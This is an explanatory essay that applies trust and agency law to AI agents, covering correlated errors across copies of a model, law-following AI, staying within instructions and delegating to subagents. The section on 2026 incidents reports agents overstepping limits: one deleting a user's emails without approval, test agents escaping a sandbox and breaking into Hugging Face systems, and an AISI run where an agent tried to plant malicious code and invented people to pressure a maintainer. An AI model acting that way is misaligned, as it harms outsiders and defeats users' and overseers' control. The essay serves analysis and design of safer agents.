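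*An Act to Reform the Standard of Fiduciary Prudence* (Maine Legislature, 1995) reprints the drafters' official comments on the 1994 Act, which explain that no type of investment is imprudent in itself. The trustee has to choose a level of risk that suits the trust's purposes, so a trust that supports an elderly widow of modest means should take less risk than one that builds wealth for a rich young heir. The trustee must also diversify, unless special circumstances make that a mistake, as when a family wants to keep its business.

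The comments justify diversification by distinguishing risks that investors are compensated for taking from risks that they are not. Investors expect a higher return from a start-up than from an established company, since otherwise few would buy the start-up. They can't expect a higher return just for owning only one industry. During the 1973 oil embargo, international oil shares fell while American oil producers and coal companies gained. An investor who held only the international companies had taken a risk that she could have removed at almost no cost.

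Finally, courts judge the trustee without hindsight, as they do company directors. "Trustees are not insurers," the drafters wrote.

### How risks combine

For a portfolio of two assets, the variance of the return is

σ² = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂ρσ₁σ₂.

Here w₁ and w₂ are the shares of the portfolio invested in each asset. The standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ measure how far each asset's return usually differs from its average. The correlation, ρ, runs from −1, when the assets always move in opposite directions, to 1, when they always move together.

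Suppose a trust holds only bonds, with an average return of 4% and a standard deviation of 10%. The trustee considers moving a fifth of the money into shares, which return 7% on average with a standard deviation of 20%. If the two returns are uncorrelated, the portfolio's variance is 0.64 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.008, so its standard deviation is 8.9%. The average return rises to 4.6% and the risk falls, even though shares alone are twice as risky as the bonds. A legal list that banned the shares would have left the beneficiary with a lower average return and more risk.

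The benefit depends on the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5 the standard deviation would be 10.6%, and at 1 it would be 12%. In this example the shares reduce total risk only if the correlation is below about 0.31.

### What a good portfolio does not excuse

Trustees must still take care over each investment, even though risk is judged across the whole portfolio. The Act requires them to make a reasonable effort to verify facts, and its drafters cite *Estate of Collins*, a 1977 California case in which trustees lent money on a second mortgage over undeveloped land. The trustees had relied on an unaudited financial statement and had not obtained an appraisal, and the court made them pay for the losses.

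In *Hughes v. Northwestern University* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court considered retirement plans governed by ERISA, in which Northwestern's employees chose their own investments from a menu. Some employees sued, alleging that the menu included "retail" versions of funds that cost more than otherwise identical versions. A lower court dismissed the claim because the menu also offered the cheap funds they wanted. All eight justices who took part rejected that reasoning, because the people who run a plan must evaluate every option and remove an imprudent one within a reasonable time, whatever else is on the menu. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Northwestern had broken that duty.

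*Hughes* fits the portfolio rule better than it may seem to, because an employee doesn't own every fund on the menu and could put all her savings into the worst one. The more expensive version of a fund also adds cost without spreading any risk. An AI agent that shows its user five hotels is in Northwestern's position, and four good suggestions would not excuse a fifth that it should have known was under construction.

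A trustee also cannot use a gain from one breach to reduce what he owes for another, distinct breach. The Louisiana Legislature's *Balancing losses against gains* states this usual rule. Suppose he wrongly lends trust money to his brother and loses $30,000, then wrongly buys land that gains $40,000. He owes the trust $30,000, and the trust keeps the $40,000. If he could net the two, a trustee who had already caused a loss would have an incentive to gamble. Likewise, an AI agent that bought an unauthorised $120 subscription could not offset the cost with $200 saved by an unauthorised change of phone plan.

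The portfolio view can also protect a cautious fiduciary from an unfair comparison. After the 2008 crash, Intel added hedge funds and private equity to its retirement funds to reduce risk, and the funds then trailed ordinary shares and bonds. In *Anderson v. Intel*, which the Supreme Court heard on 6 October 2026, the question is whether an employee who complains of such results must name a "meaningful benchmark", meaning a comparable investment. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Signals Support for ‘Meaningful Benchmark’ Requirement*, the federal government proposed that the benchmark should only have to share the fund's goals. The question was still open in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *What The Intel 401(k) Lawsuit Means For Workers In Large Plans* (2026). Under the government's test, a user could not show that her agent was imprudent merely because a friend's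 agent spends less by buying non-refundable tickets.

### A hundred errands

Suppose a user gives an AI agent 100 errands, and each carries a 2% chance of losing her $500. Each errand looks harmless because its expected loss is $10, but together they have an expected loss of $1,000.

The variance of one errand's loss is v = 500² × 0.02 × 0.98 = 4,900, so its standard deviation is $70. The formula for two assets extends to n equal errands. Each errand contributes its own variance, v, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρv, which gives a total of

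n × v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the total variance is 490,000, so the standard deviation is $700. If ρ is 0.2, the bracket becomes 20.8 and the standard deviation rises to about $3,190. The agent's 100 errands then spread risk only as well as 4.8 independent ones would. Adding more errands barely helps, because the standard deviation per errand cannot fall below $70 × √0.2, or about $31.

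The same correlation can come from different patterns of losses. In the simplest pattern with a correlation of 0.2, the errands are independent in four batches out of five and all succeed or fail together in the fifth.

| 100 errands | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.2, in this pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Standard deviation | $700 | $3,190 |
| Chance of losing nothing | 13% | 30% |
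| Chance of losing $5,000 or more | about 1 in 29,000 | about 1 in 250 |

Nearly all the risk in the right-hand column comes from the one batch in 250 that loses the full $50,000. The other batches lose about $800 on average, which is less than the independent agent loses, so a short trial would probably make the more dangerous agent look better.

As with the widow and the heir, whether a prudent agent should accept this risk depends on the user's circumstances. The Act requires trustees to consider a beneficiary's need for ready cash and any other resources they know she has. The worst batch would ruin a user with $6,000 in the bank but not one with $200,000.

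The agent can easily reduce the risk by running ten errands at a time and checking the results before it starts the next ten. A shared fault then costs at most $5,000 instead of $50,000. This works only when failures show up quickly. A wrong hotel date may go unnoticed until the user arrives, so the agent should check the confirmation before it makes the next booking. Starting all 100 errands at once is much like holding only oil shares, since it adds risk and the user usually gains very little from it.

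Correlation also affects how a court should apply the ban on hindsight. Even if errors are independent and the failure rate is exactly as expected, about one batch in 65 loses $3,000 or more, so a loss of that size does not prove carelessness. But a provider that assumed independence could not call a shared failure bad luck if it should have known beforehand that its agents tend to fail together.

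### Why copies of one model make the same mistakes

Human assistants differ in training, experience and mood, while copies of a model have identical parameters and often the same instructions, and differ mainly in the randomness in how they pick words. If training left the model with a false belief about how a certain airline writes its dates, every copy has it. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) therefore uses a single correlation for such agents, and proposes to estimate it by averaging over pairs of agents and many tasks.

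In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) gave copies of AI models identical questions. The models read the opening rounds of 250 games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and tried to work out which of two hinting conventions each player followed. When the transcript held evidence about a player, Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time. Three independent readers with that error rate would all be wrong in about 0.15% of cases, but three copies of Opus 5.5 were all wrong in 9%, which made them equivalent to 1.11 independent readers. When one copy misread a player, three others did too 78% of the time, which implies a correlation of at least 0.75. GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time, but three copies of it were equivalent to 1.64 independent readers. Making Opus 5.5 reason for 13 times as long changed almost nothing.

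Using different models helps less than people might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models and found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guesses. When both were wrong, more accurate models agreed more often, even if they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right 98.4% of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate how diverse a system is, and *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that its attempts to reduce the problem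 failed. Beaumaster and Schrater did get a modest gain from mixing four different Claude models, which jointly misread a player in 7.5% of cases.

People make shared mistakes too. Beaumaster and Schrater calculated that three human forecasters were all wrong together about 2.7 times as often as independent forecasters would be. The ratio for Opus 5.5 was about 60 on the players it had evidence about, though the tasks were very different.

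Shared errors can make failure less likely or more likely, depending on the task. Suppose a trip fails if either the flight or the hotel is wrong, and each is wrong 20% of the time. Then 36% of trips fail if the errors are independent, but only 20% fail if they are fully shared. Shared errors are worse when two copies check the same booking and each misses a mistake 20% of the time. Both miss it in only 4% of cases if their errors are independent. If their errors are fully shared, both miss it in 20% of cases, so the second check adds nothing.

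In all these experiments, several models answered the same question. The 100 errands differ from one another, so the correlation between their failures should usually be lower, and the figure of 0.2 is an assumption. It would be too low for 100 bookings on one website whose layout the agent misreads, and probably too high for a mixture of flights, groceries and birthday cards. A provider could estimate the correlation from its logs by comparing failures within a batch with failures across batches. The evidence on identical questions applies more directly when thousands of users ask for the same thing on the same day.

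### Whose portfolio counts

The provider sees results across all its users, and averages can make a harmful change look good. Suppose an update saves 90 users $50 each but makes the agent mishandle requests for wheelchair-accessible rooms, costing 10 others $200 each. The provider would see a net gain of $2,500.

A trustee could not defend himself with that figure. Under Maine's version of the Uniform Trust Code, in the section *Damages for breach of trust*, a trustee who commits a breach is liable to "the beneficiaries affected" for their loss or his profit, whichever is greater. If the provider owed a similar duty and had been careless, each of the ten could recover her $200, and the savings of the other 90 would be irrelevant. The prudent investor rule applies to the portfolio of one trust, and the nearest equivalent here is one user's account.

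A developer can still use averages to choose a procedure. If a licence check prevents many bad roofing jobs, the agent should run the check even though some users will lose a good roofer because of the delay. But the developer has to choose a procedure that is prudent for each user it serves, and the update was not prudent for anyone who needed an accessible room.

Providers can share losses between users openly by pooling them. Trust law has long let small trusts invest in common funds, where all the trusts share each gain and loss. A provider could add $10 to the price of each errand and refund every $500 loss. With 1,000 users and 100 errands each, it would collect $1 million and expect to pay out $1 million. If errors were independent, the payouts would have a standard deviation of only about $22,000. If every pair of errands had a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation would be about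 $3.1 million, and the fund could run out of money when most users needed refunds.

Insurers have noticed the same problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) judges the risk of many simultaneous claims to be low or manageable for now, partly because insurers can exclude it, but expects that to change quickly as companies come to depend on a few model providers. Insurers already cope with hurricanes, which also cause many claims together. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) notes that a hurricane has an outside trigger and a measurable strength, whereas a faulty model update can affect every customer at once without either.

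### Losses that no gain can balance

Portfolio reasoning assumes that a gain in one place can make up for a loss in another. That is true of money until the user runs out of it, but gains elsewhere can't make up for a deleted archive of family photographs, a missed asylum deadline or a private letter sent to the wrong person.

Small risks of this kind also add up. If each errand had an independent 2% chance of destroying something irreplaceable, the chance of at least one loss in 100 errands would be 87%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a failure rate of about one in 10,000 per errand. An agent should therefore keep irreversible steps out of the portfolio-wide calculation and ask before taking them, however well the rest of the batch is going.

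The portfolio-wide test does not apply to the duty of loyalty either. The drafters of the 1994 Act gave the example of a trustee who invests in a second mortgage on his own property. Second mortgages are no longer forbidden, but this one is still wrongful because he is dealing with himself. Likewise, a provider could not justify sending a user to a hotel that pays it commission by showing that her travel budget came out well overall.

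Judging risk across the user's whole portfolio leaves out harm to outsiders. Suppose she wants dinner on Saturday but has not decided where, so her agent reserves tables at five restaurants and cancels four an hour beforehand. For her this is good diversification, since it costs nothing and protects her against a bad choice. The other four restaurants are left with empty tables, a risk they never agreed to bear.

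## Obedience to instructions and its legal limits

An AI agent's instructions from its user are the first consideration in deciding whether it may reserve five tables for one dinner. Section 8.09 of the American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency requires an agent to act only within his actual authority and to comply with all lawful instructions about the work from the principal or people the principal designates. A son who has authority to sell his mother's house exceeds that authority if he gives away her furniture. If she tells him to use a particular estate agent and he hires another, he has disobeyed her, even if his choice was better.

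### Reading an instruction

Section 2.02, which Open Casebook reproduces, authorises an agent to do what the principal's words and conduct designate or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to her objectives as the agent reasonably understands them. If the agent knows what she means by a word, that meaning governs. For example, if the mother says "sell before Christmas" and her son knows that she celebrates it on 7 January, he has until then, even if most people would mean 25 December. If he doesn't know her meaning, he must read her words as a reasonable person in his position would, in light of the circumstances he has notice of and his fiduciary duty to her.

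An agent must interpret instructions in light of his duty of loyalty, so he can't choose a reading because it benefits him. An estate agent told to "take any sensible offer" may not favor a buyer because that buyer has promised to hire him next year. For the same reason, a vague request to an AI agent does not permit its provider to fill the gap with a sponsor's product.

The agent interprets an instruction when he decides how to act, which may be months after he received it. Under section 3.09, his authority ends once circumstances should lead him to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to his acting for her. The principal can also revoke his authority, but the revocation takes effect only when he has notice of it. An AI agent that works overnight should therefore check for new messages before each important step, in case its user has told it to stop.

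By this test, the agent that booked five restaurants probably went too far. A reasonable assistant told to find a table for Saturday would reserve only one, since few people want five reservations in their name.

### Trustees and directors

A trustee obeys a document, often one whose writer has died. If the trust's terms tell him to keep a house for the grandchildren and the river begins to undermine it, he cannot ask her what she would want now, and he may not simply sell. He can ask a court to let him depart from the terms, and courts can agree when events she did not foresee would defeat her purpose. An AI agent can usually ask its user instead. When she is asleep, it is closer to the trustee's position but has no court to go to, so it should wait or take the step that is easiest to reverse. (German law gives an agent some freedom to depart from instructions, as a later section explains.)

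Company directors take few orders, but they may not break the law to make money for the company. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites the Delaware Supreme Court's 2006 decision on the Disney directors, in which the court gave intent to violate the law as an example of bad faith. Suppose a haulage company's directors tell drivers to speed because the fines cost $200,000 a year and the faster deliveries earn $1 million. The directors breach their duty to the company even though it is $800,000 richer. The business judgment rule does not protect them, because it requires good faith.

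### What a principal cannot order

The duty to obey covers only lawful instructions. According to the authorities that O'Keefe and colleagues collect, an agent need not comply if doing so could expose him to criminal, civil or administrative sanctions, or if the principal has no legal right to direct the act. The mother cannot order her son to burn the house down for the insurance money, or to tell a buyer that a leaking roof is sound, which would wrong the buyer. Professional rules set further limits. An estate agent need not do something that could make her lose her licence, and a lawyer must not offer a court evidence he knows to be false, even if his client insists.

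A promise to commit an unlawful act is unenforceable, and an agent who commits one on his principal's orders is personally liable for it. Under section 3.10, an agent can give up his authority at any time by telling the principal, whatever their agreement says, though leaving early may breach their contract.

These rules free the agent from obeying illegal orders, and the rest of the law gives him a reason to refuse them, since he could go to prison, lose a lawsuit or lose his livelihood. Software faces none of these penalties, so a developer who copied only section 8.09 would build an agent that was free to refuse an illegal order but had no reason to.

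### The case for law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents to close this gap. They compare two kinds of loyal agent: a "law-following AI", which serves its principal but refuses to take illegal actions for her, and an "AI henchman", which weighs legal penalties against the benefit to her. For example, a false document might save the principal $1,500 but carry a 2% chance of discovery, which would cost her $20,000. The expected cost is $400, so the henchman would go ahead, while the law-following AI would refuse whatever the odds.

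O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require that AI systems be designed to obey the law, at least where the stakes are high, above all in government. Immunity doctrines often protect officials and the state from lawsuits, so the threat of paying damages is weakest there. Human officials can also refuse unlawful orders, and soldiers have a duty to disobey some of them, but a government staffed by AI systems that follow any order would have nobody to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues add that the law already requires obedience from other artificial actors. States charter corporations only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve a corporation that keeps breaking the law.

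Developers already limit what their models will do for users. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that in a republic, the law is a more legitimate source for these limits than values that developers choose. They cite Google's image generator, which in 2024 depicted German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse after the company had tried to make its images more varied. Many critics saw this as a sign that the company's politics had influenced its product.

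Older proposals for law-abiding machines assumed that programmers would have to translate each statute into code. Current models can read statutes and reason about them with some reliability, so O'Keefe and colleagues would train an agent to follow the law in general. They care most about constitutional law and the central parts of criminal and tort law. They don't ask for perfect obedience to every law, and they are open to letting an agent take some legal risk.

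### Whose law, and what if it is unclear or unjust?

The proposal has a basic gap, because the law binds persons and an AI agent is not one. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, admits that telling AI systems to follow the law is at present like telling cows to. Dickinson Wright notes that under the Restatement, a computer program is an instrument of the person using it. O'Keefe and colleagues would have the law impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights or personhood, while Ayres and Balkin would leave the duties with the companies. Before this question is settled, a developer can train an agent to refuse whatever would be illegal for a human employee doing the same job.

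Deciding which law the agent should follow is harder. A user in Texas may ask an agent running in Ireland to buy something in France, and the purchase may be legal in only two of the three places. Even within one country, someone has to interpret the law for every agent. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that one ruling by an American district judge could change the behaviour of all law-following agents, and suggest that a panel of randomly chosen judges hear such cases first. They also leave open whether an agent working for the executive branch could refuse to follow the president's interpretation of the law.

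Where the law is unclear, an agent that relied on its own reading might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide. The prediction would have to exclude improper ways of getting a favourable ruling, such as bribing a judge or hiding evidence. This approach also gives little guidance on rules that rarely reach a court, including many that bind the executive branch. Businesses take legal risks every day, so an agent that refused to do anything arguably unlawful would be of little use to them.

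The law can also be unjust. In a country that bans criticism of the government, a law-following agent would refuse to help a dissident publish a leaflet. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the law's moral legitimacy is imperfect and that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. They also assume a republic when they argue from legitimacy, so that argument is weakest where people have the most reason to disobey. After a refusal, the dissident can still publish the leaflet herself, but that will be less reassuring if people come to depend on AI agents for most of what they do.

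Requiring AI systems only to follow the law may also permit too much. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI systems. For example, many agents might learn to get around market manipulation rules that lawmakers wrote for human traders. Similarly, one diner who makes five dinner reservations for the same night is a nuisance, but a million agents doing it every Saturday could ruin restaurants without breaking any law.

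The proposal's supporters consider much of this unsettled. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises three days of discussion among more than forty scholars and is not meant to state a consensus.

### Proceed, ask, decline or stop

An AI agent could apply the duty by putting these questions to itself before each step that matters:

1. **Does the instruction still stand, and did it come from the user or someone she designated?** If she has withdrawn it, or would plainly no longer want the result, the agent stops and tells her. Text in a web page or a stranger's email is information and never an instruction.
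2. **Would the step break the law, wrong someone else or breach a professional rule?** If so, the agent declines that step, says why, and offers a lawful alternative if there is one.
3. **Is the step within what she asked for, on a reasonable reading?** If not, the agent asks before taking it.
4. **Could she reasonably have meant something else, and would a mistake be costly or hard to undo?** If so, the agent asks.
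5. **Otherwise** it proceeds and reports what it did.

If no way of finishing the task is both legal and consistent with the principal's wishes, the agent stops and reports that too. The agent checks legality first because the principal's consent can't authorise a wrong to somebody else.

Davis Wright Tremaine uses the request "book a good hotel in New York" to show how an agent might spend far more than its user expected. Suppose the user's calendar shows meetings in Manhattan on Tuesday and Wednesday, and the last four hotels she chose cost between $180 and $260 a night. Booking a room is lawful. "New York" evidently means the city, and her past choices give the agent notice of what she means by "good". The agent finds a well-reviewed, refundable room near the meetings for $240, books it and reports the price.

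Small changes in the facts can change what the agent should do. If a trade fair has filled the city and comparable rooms cost $520, the agent should ask, because she might prefer to stay further out or join by video. If the $240 room rises to $390 before payment, it should ask again. If an email cancels the meetings, it should stop, even though she has not withdrawn the request.

An agent that booked a $900 suite against its user's instructions would exceed its authority, but the user might still have to pay. Under section 2.03, an agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes he is authorised and that belief traces back to something the principal did. If courts applied the same rule to software, a user who gave the agent her account and card could create apparent authority. She would then owe the hotel and have to recover the money from whoever owed her the duty under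 section 8.09. The AI AGENT Act would require agents to follow users' instructions and expectations, but Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it does not specify who bears the loss when an agent fails to do so.

Suppose a user who runs a design studio tells her AI agent on 8 January to date a $12,000 invoice 30 December. The request may be innocent. If her sent mail shows that she issued the invoice on 30 December and the software stamped a new date on the copy, the agent is correcting a mistake and should proceed. If it finds no such record, it should ask her.

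She replies that her bank is reviewing a loan application and she wants last year's sales to look higher. The agent should now decline, even if she says she will take full responsibility, because the invoice would deceive the bank. It can offer to date the invoice 8 January and state that she did the work in December, which is true and may help her.

The crime of deceiving a lender usually depends on what someone knew or intended. O'Keefe and colleagues, like Ayres and Balkin, suggest an objective test instead. An agent would break the rule if it made a false statement when a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the harm. Under this test, the agent could refuse without first deciding whether it has mental states such as knowledge or intent.

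If she changes the date herself and tells the agent to send the application, it should decline that as well, because it knows the figure is false. It should withdraw from the loan application and tell her clearly that it has done so, so she doesn't assume someone is handling it. It can carry on with her travel bookings. Under the proposal, agents refuse illegal acts, and the agent's duty of confidentiality weighs against reporting her to the bank.

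An agent that refused to change the date on any invoice would never help with fraud, but it would fail every user who needed to correct an honest mistake. The Loyal Agent Evals, a set of tests described later, cover over-cautious refusals among other failures.

### Staying in scope in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, agents failed in simpler cases than these. In February a security researcher at Meta told her agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval. She reported that it deleted emails from her inbox anyway, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues. The instruction was lawful and had only one sensible reading, so a human assistant who did this would clearly have breached section 8.09.

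In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The law firm Dickinson Wright quotes a statement in which OpenAI blamed "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Dickinson Wright adds that OpenAI has defended itself against a lawsuit partly by pointing to a model it held back for not meeting its safety standards.

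The best-documented case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts by seven models to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of these attempts (about 8%), agents acted against real people and organisations on the open internet, taking 19 separate actions in total. Genasci Smith and colleagues mistake the 19 actions for 19 affected attempts, which would be about 16%.

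| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Even 8% is an unreliable estimate of the failure rate. Most of the actions came from a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, and later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left online. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, and it could not tell how strongly the agent believed the setting was fictional.

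AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it did not think models with safety training would need that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. A human agent might offer this as a defence, since section 2.02 authorises acts "necessary" to the principal's objectives. But those are the objectives as a reasonable agent would understand them. AISI wanted to measure hacking skill on its own simulated network, and deceiving a stranger did not serve that purpose. An agent that believed its task was impossible should have stopped and reported this. The faulty prompts only partly explain the behaviour, because some agents went out of scope when they had everything they needed.

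AISI concluded that containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its limits. Davis Wright Tremaine similarly advises companies to give agents only the access they need. If the email agent had been permitted to label messages for deletion but not to delete them, the researcher would have kept her emails even if it disobeyed. Restrictions like this work when the forbidden act is a distinct operation, such as deleting a message or connecting to an outside website. They would not have stopped the false invoice, because correcting a date and falsifying one require the same permission.

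## Delegation to subagents

An AI agent's access becomes harder to control when the agent can share it with other programs. For example, an agent asked to plan a week in Lisbon may start four more programs to handle flights, a hotel, museum tickets and restaurants. Programmers call these subagents. Lawyers already use the word for the helpers whom human agents appoint, and the law has long restricted such appointments.

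### From a ban to a duty of care

The traditional rule was *delegatus non potest delegare*, "a delegate may not delegate", because the principal had chosen a particular person to do the work. Trust law was especially strict about investments, and as late as 1959 the Restatement of Trusts did not let a trustee delegate the power to select them.

Langbein (1994), in *Reversing the Nondelegation Rule of Trust-Investment Law*, examined the reasons for the ban on delegation by trustees while he was helping to draft its replacement. He found one reason sound, which was that a trustee needs a court's permission to resign but could in effect resign without it by delegating everything. He found the others weaker. The ban was supposed to stop a trust from paying twice for the same work, for example, but trustees already had to keep expenses reasonable. The ban also made courts separate tasks that involve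 discretion from tasks that do not, although even menial jobs involve some. In practice, trustees hired investment advisers and then pretended to decide independently to follow their advice.

Lawmakers relaxed the ban on delegation in stages. Model statutes of 1964 and 1972 let trustees and the boards of charities delegate investment decisions, and ERISA did the same for pension plans in 1974. The 1992 Restatement then reversed the general rule, so trustees can now breach their duty by failing to delegate when a prudent person would. The Illinois General Assembly's *Delegation by trustee* still begins with a duty not to delegate anything that calls for judgment, but its next subsection permits whatever a prudent trustee could properly delegate.

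### Who answers for the helper

Agency law and trust law now both allow delegation, but they treat the person who delegates differently. Under section 3.15 of the American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency, an agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so. The subagent becomes an agent of both the appointing agent and the principal, and so owes duties to both. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct.

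Section 9 of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, which the West Virginia Legislature enacted as *Delegation of investment and management functions*, requires a trustee to take care in selecting an agent, setting the terms of the job and periodically reviewing the work. A trustee who does all this is not liable for the agent's decisions. Section 807 of the Uniform Trust Code, which the legislature enacted as *Delegation by trustee*, extends the rule from investments to a trustee's other duties and powers. Under both sections, the agent owes the trust reasonable care and submits to the state's courts, so the trust can sue the agent.

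Suppose an estate agent carelessly misstates the floor area of the mother's house, and it sells for $15,000 less than it should have.

| How the estate agent got the job | Does the son owe the $15,000? |
|---|---|
| The son, acting for his mother with her permission, appointed him as a subagent | Yes, however carefully he chose, though he can try to recover it from the estate agent |
| The son, as trustee, chose, instructed and reviewed him with care | No, the trust's claim is against the estate agent |
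| The mother hired him herself | No, he is the son's co-agent and answers to her directly |

Co-agents work for the same principal, and neither is liable for the other's conduct merely because they work together. A principal can also authorise one agent to hire others on the principal's behalf, as when a company has its office manager hire a receptionist. The manager is not personally liable merely because the receptionist turns out to be dishonest. An AI provider might seek the same protection by stating in its terms that any outside service its agent recruits works directly for the user.

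### Permission to start other agents

Section 3.15 defines a subagent as a person, so a copy of a model does not qualify. If the provider is the user's legal agent, the four Lisbon programs are its tools, and the provider is still doing the work itself. The provider has a subagent in the legal sense only when its program passes work to another company, such as a visa service.

A user who asks for a week in Lisbon has probably given permission to run the four copies, because how the provider divides up its computing makes little difference to her. Sending her passport details to a visa company does matter to her, so the agent should ask first. The AI AGENT Act also has a clause on delegation.

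If a user pays by usage, the provider has a reason to start more subagents than the job needs. A job that one subagent could do for 40 cents costs her $4.80 if the agent starts twelve at the same price each. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, suggests that agents should do short, low-stakes tasks themselves when arranging and checking the delegation would cost more than the task is worth. It also proposes "meta-permissions", which control the permissions an agent may pass on, since an agent that can use a bank account competently may be a poor judge of who else should have access to it.

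### Limits that add up

Suppose a user authorizes a parent agent to spend $2,000, and the parent gives each of four subagents the full $2,000 limit. The subagents can then spend $8,000 in total without any of them exceeding its limit. If each subagent does the same with four more, those sixteen can spend $32,000. The parent had only $2,000 of authority to give, so it has arguably exceeded its authority before any subagent buys anything.

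The limits should instead satisfy

s + l₁ + l₂ + … + lₙ ≤ L,

where L is the parent's limit, s is what it spends itself, and l₁ to lₙ are the limits it gives its n subagents. For Lisbon these could be $900 for flights, $800 for the hotel, $200 for restaurants and $100 for museums. If every agent follows the rule when it delegates, total spending cannot exceed $2,000 however long the chain becomes.

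Fixed shares can be awkward. If the best flight costs $940, the flight subagent has to ask for another $40, which the parent could take from the museum money. The agents could instead draw on a shared budget, if each agent checks the balance and reserves the money in a single step. Otherwise all four could check at the same moment, each see $2,000 and each spend it. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that reserves money against both a per-transaction limit and an overall limit before it issues a single-use credential.

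Access to information needs narrowing too. The hotel subagent needs the travel dates but not the whole inbox. Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. If one subagent may read the user's medical letters and another may write to hotels, together they could reveal her diagnosis to a hotel. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system, Bounded Agents, that keeps a history of each session so it can reject forbidden combinations of actions.

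### Passing on instructions, checking and stopping

The parent agent should pass on every restriction that bears on a subagent's task, such as a user's instruction to avoid flights before eight or to keep her budget secret. It should share as few private facts as the task allows, because each agent that holds a secret might reveal it. But a parent can withhold too much. A hotel subagent that knows only the dates and the price may book a third-floor room in a hotel without a lift for a user in a wheelchair. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents in a long chain may forward instructions without considering whether they still make sense. They want an agent to ask for clarification when a request is permitted but ambiguous.

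The parent also has to check the work. When agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A often can't observe C. Under Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, B checks C's work and sends A a signed report. A then relies on B's ability to check, which an outside body could certify. This check is weaker when B and C are copies of one model, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. A parent that accepts every report is much like the old trustees who formally made the decisions but always followed their advisers.

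Stopping the work may be the hardest part. Revocation takes effect only on notice, so if the user cancels the trip and only the parent agent gets the message, the hotel subagent may still book. The user might even have to pay, because under section 3.11 an agent can keep apparent authority after its actual authority ends. Cheong and colleagues cite an agent that started background processes with nothing to end them. It correctly identified such risks when asked about them in the abstract, but it left the processes running.

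A stop order should therefore not depend on each agent passing it on. Tomašev and colleagues propose cancelling credentials along the whole chain at once when an agent behaves suspiciously, and a user's cancellation could work the same way. A simpler precaution is to let credentials expire after, say, ten minutes, so that a subagent that misses the cancellation could keep making bookings for no longer than that. Shared subagents complicate this. If a couple have both authorised one to manage their calendar and the wife withdraws, the husband's permission still stands. VERA, another system in the survey, lets a shared agent keep its access while one independent line of authorisation remains. A loyal provider would have to make sure that the remaining access covered only the husband's affairs.

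### Two schemes for verifiable delegation

Subagents may exceed their limits, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did, so someone else has to enforce them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes a way for hotels, airlines and other services to do so. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let someone log in to one website with an account from another or allow an app to read her calendar. The user proves her identity, registers her agent, and signs a delegation token that links the two and can state the agent's limits and an expiry time. The hotel checks the token before it accepts a booking. This would also reduce disputes about apparent authority, since a hotel that could have looked up the limit can hardly claim it reasonably believed the agent was authorized to spend more.

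The scheme covers interactions between agents. In one of South and colleagues' examples, a project management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent states exactly what it understands it may do, such as read two columns of one dataset, and the user or the first agent approves that statement.

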